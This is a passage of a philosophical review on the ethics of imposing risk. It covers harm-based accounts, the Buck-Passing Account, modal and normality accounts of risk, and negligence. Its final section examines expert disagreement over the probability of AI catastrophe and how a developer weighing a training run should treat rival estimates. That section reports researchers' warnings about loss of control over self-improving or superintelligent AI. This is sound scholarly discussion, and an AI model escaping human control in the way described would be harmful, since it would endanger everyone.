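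Zhou nevertheless defends the desire-based account, and thinks perhaps the most formidable objection to it is that being at risk is not itself a harm. *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), a doctoral thesis at Cambridge, also argues that exposing people to a risk they do not want can be enough to harm them. The thesis treats risk as a probability. It counts people as harmed if they are worse off than they were before, whereas Bowen compares their lives with how they would have gone otherwise.

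The choice of comparison matters if a rival would have pointed an identical machine at Adam had Beth not done so. Adam is then no worse off than he would have been without Beth, but he may be worse off than he was an hour earlier, when nobody was endangering him. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends an account that compares the person's situation with the past and also requires the event to *cause* the person to be worse off. Philosophers still disagree about which comparison to use. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) announces a paper in which Adam Wingårdh criticises accounts like the one Bowen assumes. In the same year, Zhou surveys the field and finds significant disagreement about what counts as harm.

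Changing the comparison does not solve the problem of the two electric shocks. If both people were well beforehand, and each risk frustrated a separate desire, one person has still lost 150 units and the other 125. Changing the comparison also does not show that Adam wants to avoid risk for its own sake.

Perhaps Adam wants other people not to gamble with his life, and wants this for its own sake. Many people would say they want this, and it resembles wanting your friends to be loyal even if you would never discover a betrayal. If so, Beth frustrates Adam's desire when she fires the blank, because the desire is about what she does and believes. The Interference Objection then loses its force, and a subjective risk is a better candidate for a harm than an objective one, contrary to what Finkelstein thought. But this harm is close to Placani's affront to dignity, and Rowe would say it comes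 from the way Beth treats Adam rather than from the risk. Adam would also not suffer this harm if he did not care how strangers treated him, although Beth's act would be no more acceptable.

### Wronging someone without harming them

Rowe thinks that if risks are not harms, imposing them can still be wrong but is less objectionable. That follows only if harm is part of what makes imposing risks wrong. Parr and Slavny (2019) had already argued in *What's Wrong with Risk?* that we should look for the explanation in something other than harm.

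Parr and Slavny begin by observing that if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, whatever makes the act wrong. If it is wrong to reveal a friend's secret, for example, it can be wrong to discuss the secret in a crowded lift, even if nobody is listening. We don't have to show that the conversation harmed the friend or reduced the friend's options. They also object that theories based on harm or autonomy cannot explain why pure risks are wrong in a deterministic world.

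On their own account, risking an act is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that would make the act wrong. If killing Adam would be wrong because it would deprive him of his future, Beth acts wrongly in risking killing him because she makes him more likely to lose his future. They call this the Buck-Passing Account because it passes the explanation on to whatever makes killing wrong.

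Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, agrees with the general approach but thinks the account leaves out some reasons. Suppose an intention to kill is part of what makes a killing wrong. A man who fires a revolver at someone because he wants them dead already has this intention, so firing does not make it more probable that he will have it. The intention counts against his act directly. She adds that risking killing someone means raising the probability of killing them, so mentioning the raised probability does not explain why the risk is wrong.

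Maheshwari proposes instead that when it is wrong to risk killing someone, it is wrong because killing is wrong, a general moral fact that holds whether or not anybody dies. She uses this to answer Thomson, who had pointed out that when the gun does not fire, the player has not harmed the victim, so harm to the victim cannot explain the wrong. Maheshwari had argued in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021) that risks harm people only when they have bad effects such as distress, which is too narrow a range of cases to explain why imposing pure risks is wrong.

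Her proposal is hard to deny, but it doesn't settle *when* it is wrong to risk killing someone. Every driver risks killing a pedestrian, and killing a pedestrian is wrong, yet most driving is permissible. To distinguish ordinary driving from Russian roulette, we need to know how large each risk is and what reasons there are for taking it. The size of a risk depends on probability, so her proposal leaves open whose probability to use.

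One of Maheshwari's examples suggests an answer. Bill plays Russian roulette on Joe with a gun that, unknown to Bill, is fake. The objective risk to Joe is zero, but Bill believes it is one in six, and Maheshwari thinks he acts wrongly. Parr and Slavny can agree only if the probability Bill raises comes from his beliefs or evidence. A coarser description of the kind Glynn allows would help only if it left out that the gun is fake, and the obvious reason to leave that out is that Bill does not know it.

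If Bill wrongs Joe, wronging someone does not require an objective risk. An objective risk does not seem to be enough either. Suppose a host buys a sealed box of six chocolates from a reputable shop, and a criminal at the factory has poisoned one of them. A guest takes one at random and is unharmed. Measured by frequency, the guest's risk was one in six, but the host had no reason to suspect anything. The criminal clearly wronged the guest, but few people would say that the host did.

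These examples don't settle whether the risk depends on Bill's beliefs or his evidence, and Maheshwari means her account to cover both. The two would differ if the gun were obviously a toy but Bill had convinced himself that it was real. She compares risking a killing to starting an act that could, in other circumstances, have become a killing. A fake gun could never have killed Joe, so the comparison has to rely on what Bill thought he was doing. It is then unclear why his foolish belief should count for less than a reasonable one. If his evidence counts instead, the toy gun poses almost no risk, and any complaint Joe has must be about Bill's attitude towards him.

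The facts may also matter on accounts based on relationships between people. Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that imposing a risk on people can wrong them by dominating them, apart from any effect on their welfare. Whether the person holding the gun could have fired a live round matters if dominating someone requires real power over them, but Bill can dominate Joe with a fake if it requires only acting as though one had such power.

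Bowen leaves both possibilities open. He says we might judge the player of Russian roulette by the evidence, which supports a one in six probability of death and offers nothing to justify the risk. But he prefers to explore a right that depends on the facts, a claim people have that others not act in ways that could *easily* have injured them. On that view the sleeper may have a claim against the shooter even if the probability of a shot was zero, because the cylinder could easily have stopped one chamber further on.

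## Risk measured by closeness or normality instead of probability (2015 to now)

Bowen's proposed claim against acts that could *easily* have injured us needs an account of "easily". The philosopher Duncan Pritchard had offered one in his 2015 paper "Risk". He argued that the less the actual world would have to change for an event to occur, the greater the risk of that event, whatever its probability. This is the modal account of risk ("modal" means having to do with possibility).

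Pritchard argues for it with two imaginary bombs, as Ebert, Smith and Durbach explain in *Varieties of Risk* (2020). An evil scientist has hidden each bomb in a populated area, and nobody can find it in time. The first will explode only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery. The number of possible draws is

(49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44) ÷ 720 = 13,983,816,

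so the probability of an explosion is about one in 14 million. The second bomb will explode only if three things happen. The weakest horse in the Grand National must win by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup must beat the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen must spontaneously say a complete sentence in Polish during her next speech. Pritchard stipulates that the probability of all three is also one in 14 million. He still thinks the lottery bomb is far riskier, because only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently to set it off.

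Even if determinism is true, some outcomes that don't happen can be closer than others, because they would have needed a smaller change to the past. Gallow's coin was bound to land tails, but it would have landed heads if it had turned slightly faster. Likewise, a slightly harder flick of the cylinder would have lined the round up with the barrel. So the sleeper was at high risk on Pritchard's account, although the probability of a shot given all the facts was 0.

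The account also implies, as Thomson wanted, that the neighbour was at high risk when the lightning flash missed. To get that result, she had to count the wiring but ignore where the neighbour was standing. Pritchard can count both, because the neighbour would have been burned if standing just a few feet away. However, like Westen's counterfactual test for endangerment, the account relies on a rough judgment of how large a change is. It also can't explain every complaint about pure risk. If Bill's fake gun would have had to be built differently to fire, Joe was probably never at much risk, whatever Bill believed.

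### What people say about the bombs

Ebert and colleagues described the two bombs, with the same odds for each, to 105 native English speakers in the UK. They asked which bomb participants would prefer if they lived nearby, and whether one had a "higher risk" of going off.

| Preferred bomb | Participants | Of these, judged the risks equal |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 17 | 8 (47%) |
| Three strange events | 55 | 21 (38%) |
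| No preference | 33 | 32 (97%) |

More than half of the participants therefore shared Pritchard's preference, but 61 of the 105 judged the risks equal, and only about a third judged the lottery bomb riskier. Participants saw both stories and both questions together, so the matching odds may have made "equal" seem the correct answer.

Their preferences are also weak evidence for the modal account, because people may not have believed the odds. When Ebert and colleagues asked a bookmaker about a football result like the one in the story, it offered 5,000 to 1. If each of the three events had a probability of about one in 5,000 and they were independent, the probability of an explosion would be

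(1/5,000)³ = 1 in 125 billion.

Anyone who suspected something like this had an ordinary probabilistic reason to prefer the second bomb. Another possibility is that a lottery draw is easier to imagine.

### When the harm actually happens

No possible world is more like the actual world than the actual world itself, so on Pritchard's account, anything that happens was at maximum risk of happening.

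Ebert and colleagues object that this makes the account useless for decisions. Someone about to drill into a wall in a 1970s West Australian house wants to know the risk that the wall contains asbestos. On the modal account, the risk is maximal if it does and lower if it doesn't, so the driller can't conclude that the risk is low without first concluding that there is no asbestos. In *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, O'Sullivan and Mace (2024) add a neighbour with the same evidence and the same plan, but no asbestos in the wall. The two should take the same precautions, yet the modal account implies that they face different risks.

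Pritchard replied in 2022 that the objection confuses the actual risk with the risk it would be reasonable to believe there is. The driller could reasonably but wrongly judge the risk to be low. O'Sullivan and Mace answer that this doesn't help, since anyone who can reasonably judge that the modal risk is low can already reasonably judge that there is no asbestos. People often need to judge a risk because they can't reasonably rule out the hazard. A woman deciding whether to run a marathon, for example, may know that about one runner in 100,000 dies of cardiac arrest, but not whether she has an undetected heart condition.

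Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts that whatever happens was maximally risky, and argues for this from a rule about conditionals. Suppose I would fall into the stream if I jumped. By this rule, if I do jump, there is a high risk that I will fall. But any true statement implies itself, so by the same rule there is a high risk of whatever is true. The rule is plausible for a bad jumper, whose lack of skill explains the fall, but much less plausible when a single event replaces both the jump and the fall, because an event doesn't explain itself.

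Grossi also imagines John, who has unknowingly lived for over a month above enough nuclear waste to kill him. Surely John is at high risk of dying, and Grossi asks how that could be if there was only a low risk that the waste was there. But we know about the waste, so when we say that John is in danger, we may be judging by our own evidence, as with Thomson's warning to the man at the light switch.

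This consequence affects judgments about wronging as well as decisions. Pritchard's account avoids the criminal law theorists' result that every near miss carried a risk of 0, but it still implies that every injury carried a risk of 1. On this account, even a careful driver who kills a child imposed the maximum risk. Grossi and Pritchard can say that blame depends on the driver's evidence, but closeness doesn't tell us whose evidence should count.

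### A right against normal accidents

Ebert and colleagues suggest ranking possible worlds by how normal they are instead. An event is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, however often it happens. If six particular numbers come up in a lottery, nobody has to explain why it was those six, but a car that won't start needs an explanation, such as a flat battery. On their normality account, the risk of harm is high if harm would be a normal result and low if it would be abnormal. Abnormal events do happen, so an injury can occur even when the risk of it was low.

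Martin Smith uses this idea to revise the right against risk. Thomson's Risk Thesis implied that people infringe their neighbours' rights whenever they make toast, since a toaster could start a fatal fire. Limiting the right to high probabilities avoids that result but permits Russian roulette with one bullet among 100,000 revolvers. Smith proposes a right against others acting in ways that make harm to us too *normal* a result.

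To state this more exactly, give the most normal worlds a rank of 0, the next most normal a rank of 1, and so on. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is then

(rank of the most normal worlds with the act and the harm) − (rank of the most normal worlds with the act).

An act infringes the right if this number is below some threshold. In the roulette case it is 0, because the bullet has to be in some chamber, and it would be as normal for it to be in the fatal one as in any other. Adding revolvers doesn't change the number. The toaster could kill a neighbour only if there were a fault or a gas leak and the person making toast failed to put out the fire or raise the alarm. If each of these failures took us one rank further from normal, the number would be 2 or more.

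Smith's own example is the toaster, but ordinary driving seems to pass the same test. When a sober, attentive driver hits a pedestrian, people look for an explanation, such as black ice or failed brakes. If Beth had hit Adam while swerving home drunk, her drinking would have been enough to explain the accident.

Smith's account also replaces McCarthy's suggestion that roulette seems worse than a drive with the same probability of death because the player intends the risk. Suppose a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him toast if he plays the 100,000-revolver game on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, but the neighbour may still use force to stop him. Suppose instead that a malicious man uses his toaster solely to expose his neighbour to a tiny risk of fire. It would still be disproportionate for the neighbour to break his fingers or even smash the toaster. These cases make it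 hard to believe that intentions explain the difference.

It is less clear why normality should matter to rights. Smith tentatively suggests a link with responsibility. If making toast leads to a neighbour's death, the wiring or the gas leak is partly to blame, whereas someone who kills with a revolver is fully responsible however unlikely the shot was. But responsibility for a death can't by itself explain why a risky act wrongs someone when nobody dies. Smith would have to add that people have a claim against an act if the agent would be fully responsible for the harm it might cause.

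The accounts disagree even about simple cases. In the table, the probability and the normality are both relative to the agent's evidence.

| Case | Probability of harm | Modal risk | Risk by normality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolver with the round out of line | 1/6 | High | Maximal |
| One bullet among 100,000 revolvers, no shot | 1/600,000 | High | Maximal |
| Careful driver who kills a pedestrian | Very low | Maximal | Low |
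| Light switch, with the flash missing the neighbour | Almost 0 | High | Low |

Normality gives the verdicts most people would want about the driver and the light switch, and it still condemns both games of roulette.

### Bus companies and due care

Pritchard has also applied the modal account to negligence. Under Learned Hand's formula, a company may leave out a precaution that costs more than the expected damage. *Against the Odds* (Helmreich and Pritchard 2021) argues that the formula fails to measure care when a company operates on such a large scale that even very improbable injuries are bound to happen.

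They imagine a bus company whose brakes fail in a rare combination of temperature, air pressure and humidity, which affects at most one ride in 10,000. Safer brakes would cost the company nearly half its profits, so the formula doesn't require them. The company then buys a safer car service and discovers that bus accidents bring customers to the car service. It keeps running the buses and hopes for an occasional crash. It still satisfies the formula, but nobody would say it is taking care not to injure its passengers.

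Helmreich and Pritchard would require the company to make injuries sufficiently remote, given the costs and benefits. Suppose it runs 100,000 rides a year and expects ten accidents. For the same price, it could buy brakes that fail in only half of the dangerous weather, or an alarm that detects this weather and slows the bus safely to a halt. Even if the alarm sometimes broke down and each option left five accidents a year, they would say that only the alarm reduced the modal risk. An accident with the alarm would mean that something had gone wrong, whereas an accident with the new brakes would be what the company expected in bad weather.

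This captures something real about trying to prevent harm, but closeness doesn't seem to be what favours the alarm. A loose wire could make the alarm fail, and that would be a very small change to the world. The alarm makes accidents surprising, which fits Smith's idea of normality better. Its advantage may also be temporary. Helmreich and Pritchard say that once a safety system fails at a steady, predictable rate, the harm is no longer remote and the company must improve the system. Five accidents every year would soon amount to such a rate. The test also doesn't detect bad motives, since a company could fit the alarm and still hope it breaks.

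Helmreich and Pritchard also consider a snack that kills people with an undetectable gene, which one person in a million has. If 50 million people eat it, about 50 will die. They think the maker fails to take due care, because nothing has to go wrong for the snack to kill someone. They are more lenient about a painkiller that kills a few unidentifiable patients. Its maker also fails to take due care to avoid those deaths, but may be allowed to cause them because the drug helps so many others.

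They discuss an objection much like the one from criminal law. If remoteness depends on what would surprise a company, the company can make injuries remote by not looking for dangers, but if it depends on all the facts, every injury that happens was close. They answer that people must aim to do no harm and take reasonable measures, but need act only on what they are capable of considering at the time. This standard is sensible for negligence, but it relies on the reasonable person's evidence, much as Oberdiek's account did.

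### Improbable disasters that are close

Both alternatives to probability have trouble distinguishing between very small probabilities. Ebert and colleagues describe a third bomb, which explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up. There are about 1.1 billion possible draws, so an explosion is 80 times less probable than with the original lottery bomb. But an explosion would still require only that the balls fall differently, and no result would need explaining. The modal and normality accounts therefore count the two lottery bombs as equally risky. Pritchard accepts a similar result for a lottery whose winner is tortured, holding that each player's risk is high however many tickets there are.

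Smith's version of McCarthy's chemical case is a harder test. Dumping the chemical in a pond gives one neighbour a one in 1,000 probability of harm, and any harm would be a normal result. Dumping it in a river gives each of a million people a one in a million probability, but a high fence and a ban on trespassing keep them away from the water, so any harm would be abnormal. The probability that the river harms at least one person is

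1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

The right Smith proposes counts against the pond but may not count against the river, although the river is expected to harm 1,000 times as many people. He replies that anyone who thinks the river must be worse should look for the reason outside individual rights. This is a fair defence of the right, but it means normality alone can't determine what is permissible. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith gives normality a more limited role, using it to determine which small risks people may ignore when making decisions.

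Small risks also don't add up on either account, because the risk that one of several harms will occur is only as great as the largest of the separate risks. Ebert and colleagues think this fits some legal practice. To convict someone of theft, a court may have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant took the property, lacked permission and meant to keep it. If each finding had an independent 5% probability of being wrong, the probability of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. On the normality account, if the risk of error in each finding is low, the risk of convicting an innocent person is also low. But one could equally conclude that courts should worry about the 14% probability of a mistake.

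Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, insist that risks do add up, and combine closeness with the share of possibilities in which the harm occurs. They give each possible world a weight according to its similarity to the actual one, then divide the weight of the worlds with the harm by the total. For the revolver, suppose the actual position of the round has a weight of 1 and each of the other five has a weight of 0.9. The risk of a shot is then

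0.9 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.16.

If the round had stopped in line, the risk would have been 1 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.18. The outcome now makes only a small difference, and a near miss still carries a substantial risk. But somebody has to decide which worlds to include. Hirvelä and Paterson mention the worlds compatible with what a person knows, but don't commit to this. If we used the bystander's knowledge, we might include only positions where the gun doesn't fire, and the risk would be 0. Smith (2026) replies in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that a different interpretation of maximal risk lets the normality account partly avoid Hirvelä and Paterson's criticisms.

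### Normal to whom?

Ebert and colleagues make normality relative to a body of evidence, usually that of the person judging the risk. Given what the shooter knew, a shot would have needed no special explanation. The bystander had seen the round out of line and would have wanted to know how the gun could have fired. The sleeper's right therefore depends on whose evidence we use. Judging normality by a description of the act instead doesn't avoid the choice, because a shot is normal if the act is "spinning the cylinder and firing" but abnormal if it is "firing with the round out of line".

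Even so, the choice matters less than it does with probability. People who disagree about whether the odds of a shot are one in six or one in 600,000 can agree that a shot would need no explanation. O'Sullivan and Mace point out that the marathon runner can tell from her own evidence that her death would need explaining, without knowing which statistics apply to her. Similarly, Burri's dog owner couldn't put a number on the risk of walking Faustus, but if a good-natured dog on a leash bit a passer-by, the owner would wonder what had provoked him. But a neighbour who had seen Faustus lunge at children the week before would not be surprised, and we would still have to decide whether the owner should have known what the neighbour knew.

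## Which estimate counts when experts disagree about AI catastrophe (2022–2026)

The dog owner and the neighbour who saw Faustus lunge had different evidence, but experts on artificial intelligence disagree despite having read much of the same research. Their estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone, or do something nearly as bad, run from less than one in 10,000 to near certainty. If the danger is real, the companies building the most advanced systems expose everybody to it, and hardly anyone has consented. Whether they wrong people by doing so may depend on whose estimate counts.

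### How far apart the estimates are

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger wrote on X that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. He was backing Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company and whose own post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* notes that the estimate was Hubinger's, not Anthropic's. Nairobi Law Monthly adds that he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about later ones that might improve themselves. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the probability of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem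 Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Other well-known estimates are for different events. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of AI turning out "catastrophic".

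*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists experts' probabilities of AI "doom", from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while warning that people mean different things by the word. It lists 46% for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, which was his 2023 estimate of the probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability that most people would die in that period at 20%. In September 2026 he gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

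Forecasting projects define the event more carefully. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 88 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 29 AI experts estimated the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one question, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which had no deadline and was answered by 1,321 researchers. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but the group's *FAQ* described the results as still to come.

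The newest panel figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. They answered separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

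| Who gave the estimate | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (median) |
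| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |

So Hubinger's estimate is much further from the panel's than it appears from the two tens. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave the panel's event, which is far less severe than his, only a 1% chance by 2030 and 5% by 2050. Deadlines also change as people repeat the numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, at one point restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which cuts the time by more than half.

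The panel's figures are conditional, so they do not say how probable the catastrophe is overall. A forecaster who accepted both figures for 2100 and was 60% confident of rapid progress would put it at

(0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 2%) = 6.8%,

while one who was only 10% confident of rapid progress would put it at 2.8%. Developers also help to decide how rapid progress is, so part of what forecasters are predicting is what the developers will choose to do.

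### Credences with no frequency behind them

All these numbers are credences. AI has never wiped out humanity, so the frequency is 0 whether the reference class is AI systems, new technologies or all human inventions, but people don't take that as evidence that AI is safe. There may be a chance of catastrophe at some level of description, but we have no theory for calculating it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that we have no access to an "objective" probability of doom, though it says experts' estimates are still useful for setting priorities.

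Finkelstein, who counts only objective risks as harms, therefore has no figure for how much a developer has set back anyone's interests. Adler can at least count the fear that Coxon's post presumably caused many of its readers. The risk is no longer pure for those readers, because they know about it, but billions of other people have probably never heard of it.

Axios compares Hubinger's estimate to a head of safety at Boeing announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. It also notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If 100 of the last 1,000 flights had crashed, one more safe landing would hardly change the estimate, but a 10% estimate that mostly reflects uncertainty could change a great deal after a single informative experiment. Even so, it isn't clear why passengers should mind the second kind of risk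 any less.

Even the lowest estimate is large by the standards regulators use for other dangers. LeCun's limit of 0.01% is one in 10,000, a hundred times the threshold that the US Food and Drug Administration has traditionally used for some carcinogens in food. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an improbable event can be as worrying as a probable one if it is severe enough. With eight billion people alive, a 0.01% probability of everyone dying means 800,000 expected deaths.

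### One training run, three estimates

Suppose Dana runs an AI company and has to decide whether to train a new system. Three respected experts have read the same research. They put the probability that training it would lead to everybody's death at 0.01%, 1% and 10%. Dana sincerely agrees with the first. Let success be worth one unit of good, and let everyone's death be 5,000 times as bad as success is good. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, the expected value of going ahead is

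(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 5,000,

which is positive only if *p* is below 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. Assume that the run is permissible if its expected value is positive.

| Whose probability counts | Probability of disaster | May Dana go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts, including how things turn out | 0 or 1 | Yes, if everyone survives |
| Dana's sincere belief | 0.01% | Yes |
| Dana's evidence | Whatever the research really supports | Unclear, because the experts disagree about exactly this |
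| A reasonable person's judgment | Probably above 0.01% | Probably not |
| The gravest fair description | 10% | No |

If the facts determine whether Dana is doing wrong, nobody can tell beforehand. If everyone survives, she wronged nobody, however reckless she was. If everyone dies, no one is left to blame her or collect damages, so McCarthy's idea of promising to pay for any loss that occurs would be worthless. For smaller dangers, people can assign blame and pay damages afterwards, but a standard for risks that could kill everyone is useful only if someone can apply it in advance.

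A rule based on Dana's own belief is easy to apply, but it favours the complacent. If a rival chief executive started an identical run on the same evidence but believed the 10% estimate, the rival would be acting wrongly under this rule and Dana would not. Worried developers can answer that they would handle the technology more safely than whoever replaced them. But it would be perverse if a company could make its conduct permissible by hiring only optimists.

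It is also unclear which estimate counts as a company's. Hubinger's estimate was not Anthropic's official view, and Amodei's was about a vaguer and probably broader event. If people inside one company give very different probabilities, the law could use the estimate of whoever has the authority to start the run, but that person may have thought least about the danger.

Dana's evidence doesn't settle the question because her experts have the same information but disagree about what it supports, whereas the shooter and the bystander in the revolver case had different information. Zimmerman's revised view uses the agent's own justified credences, so applying it requires knowing whether Dana's 0.01% is justified, and the other two experts deny that it is.

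Oberdiek meant his gravest-description rule for choosing between true descriptions of a danger. Applying it to rival estimates of a single event goes further, because the evidence can support at most one of them. The result also depends on which estimates count as "fair" readings of the evidence. The rule would forbid nearly all advanced AI research if Yampolskiy's 99.9% counts as fair, but anyone who rejects that figure has to explain why 10% is fair.

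Normality, unlike the other standards, does not require a number. Axios reports that Hubinger said Anthropic still has no plan for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). If so, losing control of such a system would need little special explanation. But an expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% presumably thinks a great deal would have to go wrong first, so the experts would still disagree about what would be normal.

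### Averaging the experts

One might expect Dana to combine the three estimates. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is

(0.01% + 1% + 10%) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.7%.

The geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and takes the cube root, is

(0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.46%.

The median is 1%, and the arithmetic mean is eight times as high as the geometric mean. Each method has something in its favour. The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks exactly one of the experts is correct and has no idea which. The geometric mean treats the experts as differing by factors, so the sceptic, who is 100 times below the middle estimate, affects the result more than the pessimist, who is ten times above it.

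All three averages exceed Dana's threshold of 0.02%, so the run is forbidden whichever one she uses. But that threshold depended on how bad we assumed the disaster would be. If the disaster were only 100 times as bad as success is good, the threshold would be about 1%, and Dana could go ahead if she used the geometric mean but not if she used the arithmetic mean.

The result also depends on which experts she asks. If a more extreme sceptic who says 0.0001% replaced the first expert, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.1%. If two experts who both say 10% joined the original group instead, the arithmetic mean would be 6.2% and the geometric mean 1.6%.

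Real surveys have this problem too, because pooling estimates requires deciding whose estimates to pool, much as a frequency requires a reference class. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions presupposed that AI threatens humanity's existence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he was one of about 20,000 researchers invited. Roughly one in seven responded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their median answer to a similar question before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the surveyed researchers.

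### When both sides have heard the arguments

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that long discussion did little to bring the estimates of sceptics and concerned experts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, about half of them sceptical about AI risk (mostly superforecasters) and half concerned (all experts in the field). The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, counting only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

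The organisers also looked for questions that would soon be answered and might bring the two groups together. The answer to one of the best they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics' median probability that AI would do severe damage to humanity within the next thousand years, including through very low well-being or a large fall in population, was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. So a good part of the dispute seems to be about how soon, and how completely, things might go wrong.

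Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about what people should do when someone equally well informed and competent disagrees with them. In David Christensen's example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates shares of $43 and the other $45. Neither is usually better at sums, so both should become less confident rather than dogmatically insist that the other made the mistake. Adam Elga defended the general rule that an equal's opinion deserves as much weight as one's own. Thomas Kelly objected that this rule ignores the evidence itself. If one friend did the sum correctly, the bill supports that friend's answer, and the disagreement doesn't cancel that support.

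Elga's rule would require both groups of forecasters to change their estimates substantially, but it does not specify what the new estimate should be. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean is about 1.5%. Kelly's view permits whichever group read the evidence correctly to keep its estimate, but that doesn't help Dana, who can't tell which group did.

Some experts may also be better placed to judge the risk than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts, though highly skilled at machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety research. This might be a reason to give less weight to the sceptics among them. But people who were already worried are more likely to spend years studying the danger, so knowing the safety literature well doesn't make someone neutral.

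Elga himself thought that people in tangled disputes often don't regard their opponents as equals, because they disagree about so many related matters. That lets Dana discount experts whose whole outlook differs from hers. Doing so is reasonable when she is forming a private opinion, but it is much harder to accept as her justification to the people she would endanger, since they have no reason to share her outlook.

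### What a layperson should make of an expert's number

Most of the people exposed can't assess the research, so they have to decide how far to trust those who can. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues that experts have been wrong before, and that a rational person must allow for the possibility that they are wrong again. For the non-expert, that possibility may be the largest part of the danger.

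Suppose a member of the public hears only Dana's favourite expert, is 95% confident that the expert's analysis is sound, and thinks that if it is not, the probability of disaster is 1%. That person's probability should be

(0.95 × 0.01%) + (0.05 × 1%) ≈ 0.06%,

which is about six times what the expert said and three times Dana's threshold. More than four fifths of it comes from the possibility that the expert is mistaken. If the same listener heard only the expert who says 10%, the same doubts would lower the estimate just slightly, to 9.55%. An allowance for error makes a great difference to very small probabilities and little to large ones. It follows that an expert and a layperson can differ about the risk without either being irrational, and that Dana can't dismiss public alarm merely by showing that it exceeds her experts' figure.

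Hansson imagines opening a revolver, checking it carefully and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knows it is unloaded. But if someone then pointed it at his head and asked whether they could pull the trigger, he would say no, citing uncertainty. He thinks this is consistent, because people treat well-supported beliefs as certain in everyday life and reconsider them when more is at stake. Likewise, a developer might be entitled to treat a system as safe for writing letters, but not to treat its successor as safe when everyone's life depends on it. This is also a problem for Johnson's method in criminal law, which treats what the agent knows as settled. If how much someone knows depends on what they are about to do, the same check could put the risk at zero for one act but not for another.

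### Using a range instead of a number

If nobody can justify a single figure, Dana might say that her evidence supports only a range, from 0.01% to 10%. Burri's ideal reasoner usually declined to give even a range, but other philosophers think a range is often the only honest report of what the evidence supports. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all their questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

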